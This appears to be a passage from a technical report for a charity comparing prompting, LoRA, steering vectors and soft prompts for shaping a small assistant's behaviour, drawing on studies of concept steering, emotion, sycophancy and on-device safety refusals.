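| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
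| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |

LoRA nearly matched prompting on the smaller model but did much worse than prompting on the larger one. Moving to the larger model improved prompting by half, probably because that model follows instructions better, but made LoRA slightly worse. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain because Wu and colleagues tested it on only 20 concepts and only on the 2B model.

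The LoRA set-up was also much more limited than the charity's. It adapted only the attention output matrix. The listed layers were 5, 10, 15 and 20 for the 2B model and 12, 20, 31 and 39 for the 9B model, so it changed at most four matrices, while the charity's adapter changes 224. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters learn less, so these scores probably understate what LoRA can do. Placement may not explain the whole gap, since LoReFT had the same choice of layers and scored 0.77 on the 9B model.

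The plain vector steered badly even though Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and kept the best. But it detected concepts very well, scoring a text with the concept higher than one without it in 94% of comparisons. Vectors from a linear classifier detected concepts equally well but scored only 0.098 for steering. A developer therefore can't choose a steering vector by how well it detects the behaviour.

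Inserting a concept is also a much simpler goal than alignment. In AxBench, every answer should mention the concept, even when it is out of place. The charity's assistant has to contradict false claims and confirm true ones. AxBench doesn't test how a model responds to false claims or harmful requests, and it doesn't measure whether a method damages the model's knowledge.

### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

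AxBench also included sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. A developer can look for a feature that matches a concept and strengthen it. This method scored 0.165 on average, below the plain vector.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. Language models wrote the labels that AxBench used, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag well if it was active in most posts with the tag and few without it. They also filtered out features with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

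For several Stack Exchange forums, features chosen this way scored nearly as high on Gemma 2 9B as LoRA did in AxBench, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is indirect because its score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler tags than on those concepts, so a newly trained LoRA adapter might have improved as well.

The labels and the selection of features are more likely to explain the improvement than Jørgensen and Hansen's choice of a separate strength for each feature. They describe that choice as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen consider feature steering more useful for research than for production because it damages the model. The charity has no reason to prefer it to a prompt.

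### Expressing an emotion

Plain vectors did much better in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025). The main experiment tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct express emotions such as joy and anger. GPT-4o identified the emotion in the model's open-ended answers and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Llama also picked its current emotion from a list.

| Method | Intended emotion in open answers | Intended emotion picked from list | Fluency |
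|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Difference-of-averages vector, layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Classifier vector, all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Supervised LoRA | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO with LoRA | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

The vector in the two middle layers worked almost as well as a simple instruction, but made the text somewhat less fluent. Adding the same vector to every token suits expressing an emotion better than mentioning rental services, because an emotion can affect a whole answer. The vector added to all layers scored highest for open answers, but the team would count it as a failed method because its text fell below their minimum average fluency of 4.

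The table doesn't show that supervised training is better than DPO, because the data and the length of training could explain the difference. The supervised run trained for 2,048 steps on neutral sentences rewritten with emotion, while the DPO run trained for 128 steps on labelled posts. Both runs were among the best for their method.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering towards joy could make models worse at handling false information in a user's message and reduce their awareness of privacy. The charity should therefore repeat its false-claim tests if it makes the assistant warmer, whichever method it uses.

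### Keeping a correct answer when the user doubts it

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the charity's problem, reported in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

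One experiment compared a system prompt with steering of individual attention heads. Each head in a layer produces its own output before the layer combines the outputs. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each head's output to separate sycophantic answers from steadfast ones. They then chose the heads with the most accurate classifiers and pushed their outputs away from the sycophantic side.

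The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, so we can calculate the number of answers behind them. The next table also shows how often the models corrected a wrong first answer, because a model that rarely changes its answers would also have a low sycophancy rate.

| Condition | Gemma: right answers abandoned | Gemma: wrong answers corrected | Llama: right answers abandoned | Llama: wrong answers corrected |
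|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 of 86 (41%) | 19 of 78 (24%) | 44 of 85 (52%) | 20 of 79 (25%) |
| System prompt | 42 of 103 (41%) | 18 of 61 (30%) | 36 of 96 (38%) | 19 of 68 (28%) |
| Random vectors in heads | 37 of 82 (45%) | 25 of 82 (30%) | 38 of 89 (43%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| Steered heads | 31 of 90 (34%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 21 of 84 (25%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |

Steering halved the rate on Llama without greatly reducing how often the model corrected itself. This is encouraging for the charity, but the user in this test only expresses doubt and never supplies the right answer.

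The advantage over prompting is less certain. On Llama, the difference between 38% and 25% has a margin of error of about 13 points. On Gemma, steering reduced abandoned answers by only four compared with no change, which could easily be chance. When Genadi and colleagues reran Llama on a different split of the questions with the same heads and strength, accuracy after the user's challenge appears to have risen by only 3.6 points, compared with 12.1 in the main test.

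The team also put much less effort into the prompt than into the vectors. They used a single fixed prompt of three sentences, which told the model to be truthful and not to agree blindly. It had no worked examples and didn't say what to do when a user expresses doubt. For steering, they tried different numbers of heads and steering strengths. A better prompt might have closed the gap. Even this one raised the number of correct first answers from 86 to 103 on Gemma and from 85 to 96 on Llama, while steering hardly changed it.

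On other questions, the results were mixed. On MMLU questions, the prompt lowered Llama's sycophancy rate from 63.9% to 58.3%, and steering lowered it to 58.8%. For Gemma, the prompt made no difference, but steering lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4%.

The results depended heavily on where the vector was added. Steering a layer's whole output, the form of activation addition described earlier, left Gemma's sycophancy rate at 41.2% and Llama's at 44.2%. On Llama, adding random vectors to the attention heads worked slightly better. A classifier had identified sycophancy from Gemma's layer outputs with up to 99.6% accuracy, but as in AxBench, accurate detection didn't lead to effective steering.

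If the charity tries steering, it should therefore test individual heads as well as whole layers. Steering heads doesn't have to slow the assistant if the serving program lets the charity store the vector as a bias on the attention output matrix.

### Refusing harmful requests on a phone

A guard model reads a request and its answer, and replaces an unsafe answer with a refusal. This works well but means running two models. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) trained small models to behave as if a guard were present.

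Their preferred method is a soft prompt, which skips the words and directly trains the vectors that enter the first layer, while the model's weights stay frozen. The team placed 100 of these vectors before each request. They also trained LoRA adapters and steering vectors for the same purpose, with the loss

L = −s · min(0, log q(y) − log s) − (1 − s) · min(0, log q(y_r) − log(1 − s))

Here y is the original model's answer, s is the guard's estimate of the probability that y is safe, y_r is a standard refusal, and q is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer. Because the guard provides s, nobody has to label any data. If the guard is certain that y is safe, the loss is −log q(y), so the model learns to keep that answer, and if the guard is certain that y is unsafe, the model learns to refuse.

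Training used one pass over 10,000 prompts, with the models stored in 4 bits. The main test was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and a larger guard model judged the answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave safe answers to 71% of the requests on its own and 99% with a guard. Soft prompts raised the safety of Llama 3.2 3B by about 20%. The next table gives compute in billions of operations per token.

| Set-up | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Extra memory |
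|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 6.24 | – |
| With a guard model | 4.60 | 8.68 | 30–100% |
| With a soft prompt | 2.35 | 6.80 | under 1% |

Soft prompts had higher safety scores than LoRA at every learning rate, sometimes by more than 20 points. Steering vectors made the 1B model slightly safer but the 3B model less safe. Soft prompts and LoRA used about the same amount of memory, because the team chose LoRA adapters of rank 2 or 3 to match the number of trained values. Each method trained 200,000 to 300,000 values, which take up about half a megabyte. A single steering vector has a hundredth as many values.

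The learning rates Alfarra and colleagues chose may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. They tried seven, from 0.0006 to 0.003. The lowest is three times the rate in Hugging Face's guide and 12 times the one Raghavendra and colleagues used. A fair search would have tried lower rates until LoRA's results got worse. High rates can work for small adapters, and Wu and colleagues also searched from 0.0003 upward, but Alfarra and colleagues' experiment gives no evidence about the rates the charity plans to try.

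The adapter's low rank is a less likely cause. The model has little to learn from its own answers, so most of the new information is the guard's verdict on each of 10,000 prompts. Even a rank-2 adapter should have enough capacity for that.

The comparison with LoRA also measures only safety. Another version of the soft prompt, trained with KL divergence, was about as safe as the main version but refused 84.6% of 2,000 harmless requests, compared with 36.1% for the main version and 27.3% for the original model. LoRA might look better or worse if the test also counted unnecessary refusals.

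The size of the safety gain also depends on the judge. Granite Guardian, a different guard model, classified 95.8% of the original 3B model's answers as safe, and the soft prompt raised this to 98.5%.

The charity could adapt the method by replacing the guard with a judge that knows the debt rules, and the refusal with a correction. A soft prompt of 100 vectors would take 0.8 MB on the charity's model. Training it would need almost as much memory as LoRA, as would training a steering vector.

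### Reasoning before a refusal

Results can vary as much between sets of training examples as between methods. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and varied what the examples taught. Some models learned to refuse harmful requests directly, while others learned deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about safety before every answer.

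EASE trains a model to reason only when it needs to. The model first learns to reason from 10,000 harmful requests. In a second round, it learns to reason about 1,500 disguised requests that had fooled the original model and to respond directly to 2,750 ordinary or openly harmful ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered unsafely | School maths | Tokens per answer on everyday questions |
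|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 70.2% | 27 |
| Direct refusals | 12.7% | 66.2% | 29 |
| Reasoning before every answer | 11.1% | 69.9% | 340 |
| EASE | 3.4% | 69.8% | 33 |

EASE was the safest method and added almost no delay. The same guard model filtered the training answers and graded the tests, which may have inflated the scores of both methods that use reasoning.

Across the three models, reasoning before every answer added about 298 tokens per everyday question. Generating them would take 4.8 seconds on the charity's card, six times the estimated delay from a separate adapter. If the charity wants its assistant to reason about users' claims, it should include plenty of examples that need no reasoning.

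The choice of teacher also mattered. Shi and colleagues got better results with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher than with larger ones, probably because small models are bad at imitating very complex reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes gave harmful answers.

### Why the rankings differ

For each study, the table lists the methods from best to worst on that study's main measure. It leaves out vectors from the emotion study that made the text too poor to use.

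| Study | Model size | Goal | Data | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2B | mention a concept | 144 examples per concept | prompt, full fine-tuning, LoRA, vector |
| Wu and colleagues | 9B | mention a concept | 144 examples per concept | prompt, LoRA, vector |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 9B | mention a topic | tagged forum posts | prompt, then LoRA and autoencoder features close together |
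| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 8B | express an emotion | several emotion datasets | prompt with examples, then vector and supervised LoRA close together, DPO |
| Genadi and colleagues | 3B and 4B | keep a correct answer | TruthfulQA questions | steered heads, prompt |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 1B and 3B | refuse harmful requests | 10,000 prompts | soft prompt, LoRA, vector |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.5B to 3B | refuse disguised requests | about 14,000 examples | EASE, reasoning every time, direct refusals |

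Prompting beat the other methods when the instruction fully described the task, such as mentioning baseball or sounding angry. A model told not to agree blindly still has to decide whether its first answer was right, just after a user has questioned it. That may be why a prompt did worse against steering in the sycophancy test, though it could equally be because little effort went into the prompt.

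The word "vector" also covers methods of very different strength, so a poor result for one kind doesn't rule out the others. A vector computed as a difference of average activations and added at one layer did badly in AxBench, while vectors added to selected attention heads reduced sycophancy on Llama. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, trained vectors in every layer worked nearly as well as a prompt.

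LoRA's place in these rankings is the hardest to interpret, because neither AxBench nor Qualcomm's team tested the set-up the charity plans, with rank-16 adapters on every matrix and a sweep of lower learning rates. AxBench adapted at most four matrices, and Qualcomm's team used very low ranks and high learning rates. The sycophancy experiment didn't include LoRA. The charity would therefore learn more from running its own 700 true and false claims through each version of the assistant than from these rankings.

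### The missing comparison with full RLHF

None of these six studies includes full RLHF. Google's experiments compared full reinforcement learning with adapters, and Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO, but neither included a prompt or a steering vector. Combining their results with AxBench's wouldn't give a reliable ranking, because the tasks and models were different.

Alfarra and colleagues tried PPO, but they trained only a soft prompt and a small critic. Safety on HarmBench rose from 49.8% to 75.0% for the 1B model and from 46.3% to 71.5% for the 3B model. Both gains are measured from a model with a random, untrained soft prompt, which had made it much less safe. The original 1B model scored 71%, so PPO improved on it by only about 4 points.

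A comparison at matched cost would have to give each method the same total budget, including the search for good settings, labels and staff time. The $114 of GPU time for one full PPO run would also pay for 24 DPO runs with LoRA on the charity's 2,500 pairs, or about 120 supervised LoRA runs on its 1,000 examples.
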